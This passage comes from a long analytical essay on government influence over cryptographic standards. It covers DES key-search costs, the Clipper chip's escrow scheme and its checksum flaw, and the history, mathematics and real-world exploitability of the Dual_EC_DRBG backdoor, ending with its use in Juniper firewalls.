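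| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 214 days | $5.1 billion |

A machine that took an average of ten hours to find a 56-bit key would find more than 4,000 keys in five years, and its purchase price would come to less than $5,000 per key. An agency could use it routinely. The same machine would find only three or four 64-bit keys a year, so its owner would have to save it for exceptional targets.

Diffie and Hellman drew much the same conclusion from these numbers as the NSA. They wrote that eight more bits would "appear to outstrip even the intelligence agencies' budgets", while eight fewer would expose the system to almost any organisation of reasonable size. In 1977, 56 bits was about the right length for anyone who wanted a key that only the richest agencies could find by brute force.

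The NSA's reported request for a 48-bit key therefore fits poorly with this view. Many companies and criminal groups could have afforded a machine costing $78,000, or even ten times that. The workshop's mathematicians agreed that a 48-bit key would have been unacceptable for a standard. If Johnson is right, DES kept out ordinary attackers because IBM refused part of what the agency wanted. Either the agency was willing to expose the standard's users to many attackers besides itself, or it was bargaining and expected to compromise on a longer key.

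### What a search machine would have cost

How exclusive the access was depended on the price, and experts disagreed about it by a factor of ten.

| Source | Price | Time for a full search |
|---|---|---|
| Diffie and Hellman, 1975–77 | $20 million | 20 hours |
| Most participants at the August 1976 workshop, as the Senate staff reported | $10–12 million, after 2 to 10 years of construction | 6 months to 10 years |
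| One scientist, as the Senate staff reported | $72 million, by 1990 | 1 day |
| Tuchman, September 1976 | About $200 million, in 1981 at the earliest | About 1 day |
| Wiener, 1994 | $1 million | 7 hours |
| Electronic Frontier Foundation, 1998 | Under $250,000 | About 9 days |

NBS had held the August workshop to estimate the cost of a search. Its overall conclusion, given in *Report of the Workshop on Estimation of Significant Advances in Computer Technology* (Meissner, 1976), was that a machine that could search all the keys in about a day would cost several tens of millions of dollars and could not be running before 1990. Existing chips met the requirements for speed, density, power consumption and price individually, but no single chip met all four.

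NBS also said that its existing equipment would need 17,000 years for a key search. That figure is a poor measure of the key's security, because the search divides perfectly among machines that each take a share of the keys. A million copies of the NBS device would have finished in about six days, and according to the workshop's report, the industry would not consider an order for a million chips large.

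Tuchman said that Hellman's price for the machine left out most of the cost of development and production, and that he did not believe anyone would build it. Hellman replied that computing costs were falling tenfold every five years. On that assumption, the $20 million machine would cost $200,000 within ten years.

Later designs make it possible to check both men's estimates. In May 1994 the Canadian cryptographer Michael Wiener published *Efficient DES Key Search*, a detailed plan for a $1 million machine that would find a key in 3.5 hours on average. He used only mature technology so that nobody could accuse him of guessing about the future. His machine would test nearly 60 times as many keys per dollar as the Stanford one. At the rate of progress Hellman assumed, 17 years should have brought an improvement of about 2,500 times. Either prices fell much more slowly than Hellman expected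 or the Stanford machine would have cost far more than $20 million in 1977. The second explanation is likelier, since chips did improve at roughly the rate he assumed, and it puts the true price at or above Tuchman's $200 million. The comparison is rough, but it favours the NSA's defenders, because it suggests that DES was probably harder to search in its first years than its critics believed.

A rival state might have been able to break DES. The Soviet Union could have found $200 million, and the NSA knew how keen it was to listen to American calls. But Soviet factories were well behind American ones in making advanced chips, so a million fast custom chips would have been a serious obstacle. Even at the workshop, few people claimed that DES would stop a determined government. S. Jeffery of NBS thought that 56 bits seemed adequate against any threat costing less than $50 million and perhaps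 inadequate above that. Morris of Bell Labs considered the cipher secure against people with purely economic motives but not against those with political or military aims.

In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, unveiled a working machine that it had built for less than $250,000. The machine found the key to a test message in 56 hours, after searching about a quarter of the possible keys. It tried about 90 billion keys a second, a tenth of the speed of the machine Diffie and Hellman had imagined. Its price mattered more than its speed, because a small charity could now afford an attack on DES that was supposed to be possible only for the richest governments.

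The EFF built the machine partly because officials were still telling Congress that brute force was impractical. A chapter of its book about the project, republished by Packet Storm, describes closed testimony in June 1997 to a House committee that was considering a bill to end export controls on encryption. After the testimony, the committee removed the bill's main provisions. The EFF writes that people were hearing at the time that it would take thousands of computers and weeks to years to read one message, although experts had already published the design of a machine that would need 3.5 hours. The EFF was campaigning against the controls, so its account is partisan, and the FBI's director may have been truthful about his own agency's equipment. But an agency that benefits from a margin of access has a good reason not to tell users when others have gained the same access.

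### Five to ten years, or thirty

The Senate staff could not settle the argument over how long a search for the key would take, but they reported that the overwhelming majority of the scientists they consulted considered DES more than adequate for at least five to ten years. According to Smid and Branstad, users and vendors judged it adequate for 10 to 15 years.

These forecasts were reasonable for the attackers that most users worried about. Nobody publicly broke a DES key by brute force until June 1997, twenty years after the cipher became a standard, when volunteers with thousands of ordinary computers found one after several months. The forecasts are less certain for intelligence agencies. A government could have had a machine in 1981 by Tuchman's estimate, but not until 1990 by the August workshop's.

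Still, five to ten years was far shorter than the useful life the standard's planners expected. Dennis Branstad, who worked on the standard at NBS, told the Office of Technology Assessment in 1986 that computer security researchers at NBS and the NSA had anticipated about 30 years of use, until the late 1990s. Committees can adopt a cipher with a ten-year margin and plan to replace it in time, but DES shows how difficult that is.

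NBS reviewed DES every five years and kept renewing it. In 1984 the NSA tried to retire it by starting a programme to replace it with secret ciphers of the agency's own design, sealed inside chips. Smid and Branstad list several problems with this plan: only selected manufacturers could take part, no one could run the ciphers in software, and foreign companies probably couldn't make compatible equipment. According to Johnson, the banks, which had invested heavily in DES, asked in 1987 that nothing change for the time being. By then the main American clearing house for large payments was using DES to protect messages worth $1.5 trillion a week from alteration.

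In his foreword to the EFF's book, Diffie (1998) wrote that "cryptosystems have nine lives." He argued that no proof that DES was insecure would outweigh the money people had spent on DES equipment, and he expected them to go on using it for decades. NIST withdrew the standard in 2005, 28 years after adopting it and seven years after the EFF built its machine.

The cipher's users were also exposed for longer than these dates suggest. An eavesdropper who couldn't afford to search for the keys in 1985 could store the encrypted messages and search in 1998. A payment instruction would usually be worthless by then, but a medical record or a diplomatic message might still be valuable.

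If computing costs halve every 18 months, each extra bit of key adds 18 months before a search falls to a given price, and eight bits add 12 years. Searching for a 56-bit key cost the EFF $250,000 in 1998, so a search for a 64-bit key would have fallen to that price in about 2010, after NIST had withdrawn DES. Volunteers did find a 64-bit key to a different cipher in 2002, but it took hundreds of thousands of them nearly five years. So a 64-bit key would probably have protected most users against private attackers for the whole life of the standard.

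The workshop participants disagreed about the drawbacks of a longer key. Motorola had told NBS that making the chip 10% more complex would delay production by about two years, and Collins, another manufacturer, had said that a longer key would rule out its high-speed chip. The mathematicians concluded that a 64-bit key would have been better but was not worth delaying the standard for. Hellman himself said he was prepared to agree that DES was probably the best standard available at the time. Smid and Branstad later wrote that the key could have been longer "at little additional cost", but that people feared a change would make the equipment impossible to export.

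Several participants had a simpler answer for worried users: encrypt everything twice with different keys. Morris said this would double the effective key length, to 112 bits. Diffie and Hellman showed in 1977 that it does not. An attacker who has one piece of text and its encrypted version can do the following:

1. Encrypt the text under each of the 2⁵⁶ possible first keys and store the results.
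2. Decrypt the encrypted version under each of the 2⁵⁶ possible second keys.
3. Look for a result that appears in both lists, and test that pair of keys on another piece of text.

This takes about 2⁵⁷ operations, only twice the work of attacking ordinary DES, though the attacker needs enormous storage. Users had to encrypt three times to gain real protection, and many banks eventually did. The view's supporters are right that a visible limit lets informed users protect themselves, but here even a room full of experts suggested a remedy that was much weaker than it looked.

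### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the White House announced the Clipper chip, this time openly seeking government access to encrypted communications. The chip would encrypt telephone calls with Skipjack, a secret cipher designed by the NSA, and the government would keep a copy of each chip's key. The announcement came towards the end of a period in which, according to *NSA’s Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015), the NSA "sought control of private-sector communications security".

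Clipper avoided the main faults of a short key by making access depend on legal authority instead of computing power. Its cipher, Skipjack, had 80-bit keys, and the Stanford machine would have needed about 38,000 years to search them all. Rich foreign governments could not simply buy a machine to find the keys, and cheaper computers would not soon weaken the protection. Five outside experts, including Tuchman, examined the cipher in 1993 at the government's invitation. They estimated that it would be 36 years before a Skipjack search cost as little as a DES search did then, based on 18 months for each of the 24 extra bits.

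The government's access worked like this:

1. The factory gave each chip a serial number and its own permanent 80-bit key. Two government bodies, NIST and a branch of the Treasury, each held one half of that key, and neither half was of any use alone.
2. At the start of a call, the two telephones agreed on a temporary key for that call.
3. The sending chip encrypted the temporary key with its permanent key. It added its serial number and a 16-bit checksum, encrypted the whole package with a key that all Clipper chips shared, and sent the resulting 128 bits with the call. The government called this package the Law Enforcement Access Field (LEAF).
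4. The receiving chip checked the checksum and refused to decrypt the call if it was wrong.
5. Investigators with a wiretap order could open the LEAF, read the serial number, obtain both halves of the permanent key and recover the temporary one.

The fourth step was meant to stop people from using the NSA's strong cipher without giving the government access. But the receiving chip did not have the sender's permanent key, so it could only test the checksum and could not check whether the LEAF contained the key to the call.

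In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed how to exploit the 16-bit checksum in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*. The checksum has only 65,536 possible values, so about one random 128-bit number in 65,536 will pass as a LEAF. A user can feed random numbers to their own device until it accepts one, then send that number with the message. Blaze tested a computer card that used the same access system, and each attempt took about 38 milliseconds, so finding a number that passed took 42 minutes on average. The recipient's unmodified device would accept the message, but investigators who opened the LEAF would find nonsense.

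The trick was too slow for an ordinary telephone call, because the user needed a new number for every temporary key. It was more practical for email and stored files, and someone with several cards could split the work among them. A 32-bit checksum would have raised the average search time on one card to about five years, though the designers would have had to find room for it in the LEAF. Two people willing to cheat had easier options, such as encrypting their messages with another cipher before they reached the chip.

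Blaze's method let users keep Clipper's encryption while removing the government's access, which is the reverse of the usual worry about a backdoor. It did not break Skipjack or help anyone listen to another person's calls. Clipper's other problem, which no checksum could solve, was that its use was voluntary and its purpose was public. The people the government most wanted to overhear could choose something else, and foreign buyers had little reason to want a telephone whose keys the American government held. Few people outside the government bought one.

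## The view that an agency at the table is an attacker: Dual_EC_DRBG

Unlike the Clipper chip, a hidden weakness does not put buyers off. Many cryptographers believe that the NSA planted one in the random-number generator Dual EC. They conclude that other participants should treat an agency that helps write a standard like any other attacker.

Bernstein and colleagues make the fullest case for this view. They think the evidence strongly suggests a "deliberate, coordinated, multi-pronged attack" on everyone between the designer of a generator and its users. They say the attack included the design itself, published evaluations that praised it, pressure on three standards bodies, a later edit that made the weakness easier to exploit, and money for a software company.

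Most of these steps also have an innocent explanation. In *The strange story of “Extended Random”*, on the blog A Few Thoughts on Cryptographic Engineering, the cryptographer Matthew Green writes that nobody really gets absolute proof in this field, so he looks for patterns of unlikely coincidences. The case against the NSA therefore depends on whether the innocent explanations are still plausible when considered together.

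### How the generator works

Dual EC uses an elliptic curve, which here means the set of whole-number pairs (x, y) that satisfy an equation such as y² = x³ + ax + b. All arithmetic is modulo a large prime, so only the remainder after division by that prime counts. A fixed rule, called addition, combines any two points on the curve into another point on it. Adding together *s* copies of a point P gives the point *s*P. A computer can find *s*P quickly even when *s* is 256 bits long, but no ordinary computer can work back from P and *s*P to *s* on a well-chosen curve of that size.

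The standard specifies two points on the curve, P and Q. The generator's internal state is a secret number *s*. In the notation below, x(*s*P) means the x-coordinate of *s*P. The generator repeats two steps:

1. It computes x(*s*Q), which is 256 bits long, drops the top 16 bits and outputs the other 240 (30 bytes).
2. It replaces *s* with x(*s*P).

Now suppose an attacker knows a number *d* such that P = *d*Q. The attacker sees one output and recovers the point it came from, *s*Q. Multiplying this point by *d* gives *d*(*s*Q) = *s*(*d*Q) = *s*P, and the x-coordinate of *s*P is the generator's next state. From then on, the attacker can run the same algorithm as the victim and get the same "random" numbers.

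The 16 dropped bits slow the attacker down only slightly. They have 65,536 possible values, and about half of these give a number that is not the x-coordinate of any point on the curve. For each of the remaining 32,768 or so, the attacker computes the next state and checks whether it would produce the generator's next output. Each x-coordinate belongs to two points, (x, y) and (x, −y), but both lead to the same next state, so the attacker needs to try only one.

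A toy version is small enough to check by hand. The curve y² = x³ + 2x + 2, with arithmetic modulo 17, has 18 points that can be written as coordinates. Let P = (5, 1) and Q = (7, 11). Doubling Q gives P, so the secret number *d* is 2. The toy generator publishes only the last decimal digit of x(*s*Q), to imitate the dropped bits.

| Round | State *s* | x(*s*Q) | Published digit | Next state, x(*s*P) |
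|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 10 | 0 | 16 |
| 2 | 16 | 13 | 3 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 7 |

An eavesdropper who knows *d* sees the digit 0 in the first round. Coordinates on this curve run from 0 to 16, so the full number was either 0 or 10. Both are x-coordinates of points on the curve, such as (0, 6) and (10, 6). Doubling (0, 6) gives an x-coordinate of 9, and doubling (10, 6) gives 16, so the next state must be 9 or 16. The generator would publish 9 from state 9 and 3 from state 16. When it publishes 3, the eavesdropper knows that the state is 16 and can predict that the following digit will be 9.

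A suitable *d* exists for any such pair of points on the real curve, but it can't feasibly be calculated from the published P and Q alone. Whoever chooses the points can easily know *d* by picking it at random first and then computing the Q that matches it. The resulting Q looks exactly like a randomly chosen point.

A rival without *d* would have to solve the problem on which elliptic-curve cryptography depends, so only the agency would have access. That would hold only if nobody replaced *Q* with their own point, as an intruder later did in Juniper firewalls.

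### The drafts of 2003 and 2004

An ANSI committee for banking standards began work on X9.82, a standard for random-number generation, in about 1998. The NIST cryptographer John Kelsey, who joined in 2003, recalls in *800-90 and Dual EC DRBG* that the project made very little progress at first and eventually became mainly a government effort by NIST and the NSA. NIST later published its own parallel version, with four generators. Kelsey's *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review* (2015) says that NIST supplied two of them and the NSA supplied the other two, including Dual EC.

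Meanwhile, ISO was well into drafting its own standard, which did not include Dual EC. In 2003, 19 of the 24 countries that voted approved the draft. Most of the more than 150 comments were small corrections, and only the American one objected to the whole document. In it, the United States called the draft too shallow and proposed a 153-page replacement based on X9.82, which included Dual EC with the same P and Q that NIST later standardised. ISO accepted the proposal and published the new standard in 2005.

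The comment gave a plausible reason, that X9.82 was further developed, and Dual EC was only one part of the replacement. But a 2013 *New York Times* report, which Bernstein and colleagues quote, makes this look worse than ordinary committee politics. The newspaper reported that the NSA had pushed the standard aggressively on the international group and had privately called the effort "a challenge in finesse."

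NIST presented the American work at a public workshop in July 2004. Several NSA employees took part, but Don Johnson of the security company Entrust gave the talk on Dual EC. He acknowledged it was slow but said it offered "increased assurance". The argument was that its security rested on a well-studied problem in number theory. This is true only if nobody knows *d*.

That October, Kelsey emailed Johnson to ask where Q came from. Johnson replied that it was, in essence, "the public key for some random private key." This meant that somebody had picked a secret number and multiplied P by it to get Q, and anyone who has that number can calculate *d* immediately. Johnson added that Q could instead have been generated the way the standard base points were, but that the NSA had "kyboshed this idea" and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. Kelsey wrote in 2014 that he hadn't understood at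 the time why this mattered.

The email is the most damaging document from the years before adoption. Generating Q by a public procedure would have made it much harder for anyone to know *d*. Bernstein and colleagues find it hard to imagine a legitimate reason for forbidding Johnson to talk about such a procedure. But Johnson didn't work for the NSA, and his message is a secondhand account of what the agency did and wanted.

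### Who knew about the backdoor by 2005

At least two groups worked out the attack before the standard was finished. Dan Brown and Scott Vanstone of the Canadian company Certicom, who took part in the ANSI discussions, filed a provisional patent application in January 2005. The application described how someone who knew the secret number could predict the generator's output, suggested using this to give "trusted law enforcement agents" access, and explained how to choose the points so that nobody would have the number. Brown later said he had wanted to make the possibility public, "at first quietly", and had expected this to make NIST drop the default points.

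The US patent office sent the application to the Department of Defense, which reviews inventions that might need to be kept secret. Bernstein and colleagues conclude from this that the NSA knew of the backdoor by April 2005. The department recommended against secrecy, and the international patent office published the full application in July 2006. An agency desperate to hide the attack might have asked for a secrecy order, but Certicom would have learned from the order that it had found something important.

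Niels Ferguson, a Microsoft cryptographer, reported the same attack to the ANSI committee in 2005, according to Kelsey. The NSA answered that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way", that it wanted existing devices that used them to be able to get FIPS validation, and that letting other users generate their own would be reasonable. This reassured the committee, and the backdoor, in Kelsey's words, "didn't seem like a real threat." He says the obvious fix was to generate new points in a way that others could check, but at least one vendor had already built a product with the original ones.

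### Adoption in 2006

NIST published its draft of SP 800-90 in December 2005 and asked for comments by 1 February 2006. In March the Norwegian mathematician Kristian Gjøsteen sent NIST a paper showing that Dual EC's output was not properly random. In May, Berry Schoenmakers and Andrey Sidorenko of Eindhoven University of Technology improved on this result and concluded that the generator was insecure.

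The bias exists because the generator drops too few bits. On average, 32,768 of the 65,536 ways to fill in an output's missing bits give a point on the curve. The number varies between outputs, typically by a hundred or so, and outputs that match more points come up slightly more often. Gjøsteen described the practical impact as modest, but he saw no excuse for such a flaw in a generator whose selling point was its mathematical assurance.

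Dropping many more bits would have removed the bias. It would also have closed the backdoor, because an attacker who had to guess 128 missing bits instead of 16 would never finish. Nobody had yet warned the public about the backdoor, so the mathematicians who proposed this change were thinking only of the bias. NIST continued to drop only 16 bits. Gjøsteen's paper had arrived after the comment deadline, but NIST acted on comments that Johnson sent as late as 31 March. Kelsey has since acknowledged that the bias violated NIST's own requirements for a generator.

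The final text of June 2006 let users generate their own P and Q, but an appendix recommended against it. Another paragraph required the supplied points in any application that needed FIPS validation, so a company that sold encryption to the federal government had to use them if it used Dual EC. Kelsey said in 2013 that, as far as NIST knew, nobody had ever generated their own points.

This rule protected a backdoor more than anything else in the text did, but there is no evidence that anyone wrote it for that purpose. It was already in the ANSI draft of June 2004, before anyone had raised the problem with the committee. Fixed numbers are also easier for testing laboratories to check. The editors may simply have failed to revisit the rule when they added the option of other points.

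### The change of March 2007

Nine months later, NIST changed the algorithm. *Modification in SP800-90 in March 2007*, a web page by cryptographers who studied Dual EC, explains what the change did.

The standard lets an application mix extra material, such as the current time, into the generator's state. In the 2006 version, the generator did this between producing an output and updating the state. It hashed the material to get a number H and XORed H with *s*. An attacker who knew *d* could still turn the output into *s*P, but the next state was now x((*s* ⊕ H)P), and there is no obvious way to get from *s*P to (*s* ⊕ H)P, even for someone who knows H. The backdoor therefore failed for any application that mixed in new material before each 30-byte block.

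The 2007 version updates the state once more before mixing in H, replacing *s* with x(*s*P), which the attacker can calculate. An attacker who can guess the extra material can then follow the generator again.

NIST's stated reason for the extra update was "backtracking resistance". Someone who stole the state of the 2006 generator could work out the last number it had produced, and the update prevents this. The web page calls this an obscure danger and points out that reversing the order of the two steps would have removed it with less computation. It suggests that the NSA's original design had no extra input, that NIST added it for consistency with the other generators, and that the NSA then noticed the damage and got it repaired. It explicitly leaves open whether anyone meant the change to have this effect.

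The 2007 repair may have mattered little in practice. Checkoway, Fredrikson and colleagues (2014), in *On the Practical Exploitability of Dual EC in TLS Implementations*, attacked four pieces of real software, and none of their attacks needed it. Microsoft's software followed the 2006 version by mistake, because it computed the extra update and then ignored the result.

### A public warning and NIST's answer

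In August 2007 Dan Shumow and Ferguson, both of Microsoft, described the backdoor in a short talk at Crypto, the field's main annual conference. *On the Possibility of a Back Door* reports that they replaced Q with a point of their own for which they knew the secret number, and that in every test 32 bytes of output were enough to identify the generator's state. They suggested dropping about half the bits of each output and generating a new random Q for each copy of the generator.

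Shumow and Ferguson did not accuse anyone. Under the heading "WHAT WE ARE NOT SAYING", one of their slides listed the claim that NIST had put in a backdoor on purpose. They didn't know how the designer had chosen Q, so they couldn't tell whether the designer knew *d*.

The security writer Bruce Schneier brought the problem to a wider audience that November, writing in Schneier on Security's *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?* that the weakness "can only be described as a backdoor." NIST replied in a letter that it had "no evidence that anyone has, or will ever have" the secret numbers and was therefore not withdrawing the algorithm.

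NIST's statement was probably true, but it was a poor test for a security standard, because nobody outside the NSA could have had such evidence. Most users would have lost little if NIST had removed the generator, since the standard contained three others and Dual EC was about a hundred times slower than any of them, even with every known optimisation. Dozens of commercial software libraries that included Dual EC eventually appeared on NIST's list of validated products, although most academic cryptographers had assumed that nobody would use it and stopped paying attention.

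### The documents of 2013

On 5 September 2013 the *New York Times*, the *Guardian* and ProPublica published stories based on files from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The files describe the SIGINT (signals intelligence) Enabling Project, on which the NSA spent about $250 million a year. As Checkoway and colleagues summarise it, the project worked with technology companies, openly or covertly, to make their products "exploitable through SIGINT collection". Its targets included TLS, internet telephone calls and the private networks that companies use for remote access.

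This plan explicitly included standards. *Dueling over Dual_EC_DRBG* (Kostyuk and Landau, 2022) quotes the published documents' aim to "influence policies, standards and specification for commercial public key technologies." This is very strong evidence for the general claim that the NSA treated standards work as an intelligence operation, because it comes from the agency's own description of its goals.

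The evidence that Dual EC was part of the operation is less direct. The *Times* wrote that classified memos "appear to confirm" that the NSA had engineered the weakness two Microsoft cryptographers found in 2007. The original story did not name Dual EC, but the description fits nothing else. Readers have to rely on the newspaper's hedged interpretation of the memos. Kostyuk and Landau conclude that there was "strong reason to believe" the NSA knew how P and Q were related. NIST quickly told people to stop using the generator and later removed it from the standard.

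### RSA's ten million dollars

The most important commercial user of Dual EC was RSA, an American security company whose BSAFE toolkit supplied encryption to many other companies' products. The toolkit used Dual EC unless a programmer selected something else. Menn (2013), in *Secret contract tied NSA and security industry pioneer*, cited two sources familiar with the contract and reported for Reuters that it made Dual EC the default and that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million under it. That was more than a third of what the relevant division had earned in the previous year, according to securities filings.

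Menn also interviewed a dozen current and former RSA employees. Most said the company had been wrong to accept the contract, but several said government officials had misled it by presenting the generator as a technical advance. RSA had led the opposition to the Clipper chip in the 1990s, so it was an unlikely company to help the NSA knowingly.

Within days, RSA "categorically" denied entering a secret contract to include "a known flawed random number generator" in its products, in a statement quoted in Schneier on Security's *NSA Spying*. The company said it had made Dual EC the default in 2004, when the NSA had a trusted role in strengthening encryption. HotHardware's *RSA Categorically Denies $10 Million Secret Contract with NSA* reported that RSA also said it had never hidden its relationship with the agency. A post from Princeton CITP, a technology-policy centre, called the response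 an "artfully worded quasi-denial". The denial would be true if RSA had taken the money without knowing of a flaw, or if the contract had not been secret.

Art Coviello, RSA's chairman, gave another reason in February 2014. He said that RSA's encryption toolkits by then sold mainly to the federal government and its suppliers, and that using Dual EC as the default helped them meet certification requirements. This explains why RSA offered an approved generator, but not why it kept the slowest one as its default after 2006, when NIST had approved three faster ones and researchers had publicly criticised Dual EC.

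RSA's early decision to use Dual EC may also have helped it get approved as a standard. Computerworld noted Menn's finding that the NSA used Dual EC's presence in RSA's software to help persuade NIST to approve it. This fits Kelsey's recollection that the ANSI committee kept the original points partly because a vendor had already used them, though he doesn't name the vendor. If it was RSA, the committee kept the NSA's points partly because of a product that the NSA had paid for.

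### Extended Random

An attacker can use the backdoor only if the victim reveals enough of the generator's output. A TLS server normally sends 28 random bytes unencrypted, two bytes short of a full Dual EC block, so the attacker has to guess the two missing bytes as well as the two that the generator drops. This raises the number of points to try from about 2¹⁵ (33,000) to about 2³¹ (two billion).

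In 2008 Eric Rescorla, a consultant, and Margaret Salter of the NSA proposed Extended Random, an extension to TLS that would let each side send up to 65,535 more random bytes unencrypted. They wrote that the Department of Defense had asked for the extension and supported the work. The department's reason was that the public random value should be at least twice as long as the security level, so a connection with 128-bit security would need 256 bits instead of the usual 224.

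Bernstein and colleagues find no security benefit in this. The public value only has to be different each time, and a server that generated 10¹⁸ values of 224 bits would have less than one chance in 10³¹ of ever repeating one. The longer value does help someone who knows *d*. It contains a full block of output, so the attack takes about 1/65,000 as much computation and becomes feasible against versions of Dual EC on larger curves.

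Extended Random is suspicious only in combination with Dual EC, because the extra bytes from a sound generator would reveal nothing useful to an attacker. Three similar proposals appeared between 2006 and 2010, but the body that maintains TLS did not standardise them or Extended Random.

Checkoway and colleagues found working code for Extended Random in RSA's toolkit for Java, disabled by a single setting. In 2014 they had no evidence that RSA had ever shipped a version with it enabled. However, an earlier survey of internet traffic had found that the user's software requested Extended Random in about one connection in 77,000.

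### Testing the attack on real software

Predicting a generator's output in a laboratory is easier than decrypting someone's web traffic, because real programs restart their generators, mix in extra material, and use the random numbers in different orders. Checkoway and colleagues measured how much these practices protect users from someone who knows *d*.

They didn't know *d* for the official points, so they made their own:

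1. They chose a random number *e* and computed a new point, Q′ = *e*P. They could then calculate the matching *d*.
2. They replaced Q with Q′ in four TLS libraries. RSA's and Microsoft's code was not public, so they had to take the programs apart to find the points and get past the checks against tampering.
3. They recorded encrypted connections made with the altered libraries.
4. They tried to decrypt the recordings as an eavesdropper would, using only what had passed over the network and *d*.

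The attack worked on all four. The times below are for the worst case on a small research cluster with 16 processors.

| Library | Dual EC is the default | Time to break a connection |
|---|---|---|
| RSA BSAFE for C | Yes | About 2 seconds |
| RSA BSAFE for Java | Yes | 64 minutes |
| Microsoft SChannel, using earlier connections too | No | 63 minutes |
| Microsoft SChannel, from one connection | No | 3 hours |
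| OpenSSL with a bug fixed, when the attacker knows the process number and a counter | No | About 1 second |
| OpenSSL with a bug fixed, when the attacker knows only the counter | No | 83 minutes |

Small programming decisions caused most of the differences. RSA's C library saved unused random bytes for later, so two consecutive public values it sent contained a complete 30-byte block between them. RSA's Java library exposed only 28 bytes. OpenSSL mixed in the time, a counter and the process ID before each request. The attacker had to guess any part of these they didn't know, and each unknown bit of the counter doubled the work.

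The official OpenSSL library could not run Dual EC because a bug shut the generator down as soon as it started, even though the library had passed FIPS validation. The researchers had to fix the bug before they could attack the generator. It is therefore possible that nobody ever used Dual EC in OpenSSL, unless a company had quietly made the same fix.

For most of the attacks, the electricity needed to break one connection cost between a thousandth of a cent and a dollar. With about 100,000 processors, an agency could break a connection from RSA's or Microsoft's libraries in under a second, even years later if it had recorded the traffic. Checkoway and colleagues thought RSA's C library was weak enough to allow mass surveillance of everyone who used it. For the other libraries, they thought whether mass surveillance was possible would depend on the attacker's computing power and the volume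 of traffic.

How many people were exposed is much less clear. The team scanned the internet and received usable replies from 21.8 million web servers. Only 720 showed the mark that identifies RSA's Java library. RSA's C library leaves no such mark by default, so the scan could not count servers using it. About 2.7 million servers appeared to run Microsoft's library, but they would have been vulnerable only if an administrator had switched Dual EC on. The scan also covered only public websites, so it would have missed most private networks and devices.

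### Richard George's reply

Richard George, the retired NSA technical director who had defended the agency's role in DES, discussed Dual EC in a May 2014 talk that Bernstein and colleagues quote. He said that the agency had wanted Dual EC for its own use, and that he had told the standard's editors nobody else would choose it because it "looks ugly" and was "really slow". Other people could use any parameters they wanted, he said, as long as the NSA's own stayed in the standard.

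This account fits some of the evidence. It matches what the NSA told the ANSI committee in 2005, when it asked for FIPS validation of existing devices and accepted that others might generate their own points. It also explains why the generator was so unattractive, since an agency that wanted to catch many users would have done better with a fast one.

But George's account doesn't explain the order to Johnson, or why the NSA would pay RSA to make Dual EC the default for thousands of other people if it expected nobody else to use it. Bernstein and colleagues point out that the standard could have recommended a new Q that nobody controlled and kept the old one as an option for the NSA's devices. They knew of no public comment from the NSA on the payment, the order to Johnson or the rule that tied validation to the supplied points.

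George may still have been sincere. He worked for the side of the NSA that protects American systems, while the SIGINT Enabling Project served the side that collects intelligence. He may not have known what the intelligence side planned to do with the generator, though no public document shows how much the two sides told each other.

George was wrong about one technical matter. He said he had challenged critics to generate their own parameters and show that the attack worked in real life, and that "no one has done it yet." But Shumow and Ferguson had recovered the generator's state with their own Q in 2007. In December 2013 the programmer Aris Adamantiadis published code that did it from a single 30-byte output. Checkoway and colleagues had released their results on complete TLS connections in April 2014, a month before George spoke.

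The argument over motive has continued. On the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever (2024), Green and the security engineer Justin Schuh debated whether the NSA had planted a backdoor or merely blundered.

### Did the NSA keep *d*?

The mathematics and the experiments prove that whoever chose Q could have kept a working backdoor. Kelsey's statements for NIST establish that the NSA supplied both points. Nobody has published *d* or a message that the NSA decrypted with it, so any stronger claim is an inference.

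Someone at the NSA could very likely have known *d* at some point. If Johnson described the method correctly, a computer at the agency generated the private number before it generated Q. An honest designer would then have destroyed the number, and the agency's phrase "a secure, classified way" is compatible with that.

The evidence that the agency kept *d* is circumstantial but strong. From 2005 onwards the NSA knew that other people had noticed the problem. It could easily have ended the suspicion by agreeing to a new Q, but it defended the old one. It reportedly paid to spread the generator, and its own documents describe a large programme for weakening commercial encryption. A blunder could explain the original design, but it explains what the agency did afterwards much less well.

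The least certain part is whether the NSA ever read anyone's messages this way. The 2014 experiment shows that doing so would have taken little computing power, and an agency that had gone to so much trouble would presumably have used the result. But no public document identifies a victim, and even in 2015 Kelsey wrote only that the NSA "is alleged" to have chosen points with a backdoor.

Users can decide whether to trust the generator without settling any of this. If someone else could have kept *d*, users' security depends on that person's honesty, which they cannot check. This is a strong argument for treating an agency's contributions as an attacker's, because it doesn't require proof of bad faith. The same caution applied to DES would have led people to reject substitution tables that were much better than random ones. But outsiders could measure the strength of those tables once they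 had discovered differential cryptanalysis, whereas nobody can tell from Q whether the NSA destroyed *d*.

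## Does access meant for one agency stay with that agency?

Assuming the NSA kept the secret number behind Dual EC, people disagree about whether others could also exploit the weakness. Those who would let an agency keep some access predict that only the agency will be able to use a well-designed weakness, because rivals will lack the money or the secret needed. Those who regard the agency as an attacker expect others to eventually find the way in, steal the key or replace it with their own.

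The second prediction has no deadline, so it can't be refuted, however many years pass without it coming true. A fairer test is whether the access stayed exclusive while people still relied on the weakened system. Two cases are documented well enough for this test: the firewalls of Juniper Networks and the weak "export-grade" encryption of the 1990s.

### Dual EC in Juniper's firewalls

Juniper, a Californian maker of network equipment, sold NetScreen devices that combined a firewall with a virtual private network (VPN), which encrypts an organisation's traffic as it crosses the internet. According to Bloomberg's *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers* (2021), the customers included major banks, nine of the top ten telecommunications companies and the US Defense Department. In October 2008 Juniper released version 6.2 of the devices' operating system, ScreenOS,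 which included Dual EC.

A former senior US intelligence official and three Juniper employees told Bloomberg that the Pentagon had made Dual EC a condition of some future contracts. Juniper's engineers knew that some experts suspected a backdoor, but the company wanted to keep a large customer. A Reuters story carried by Claims Journal in 2020 supports part of this account. It reported that Juniper told security researcher Andy Isaacson in 2016 that it had installed Dual EC because of a "customer requirement", but didn't name the customer.

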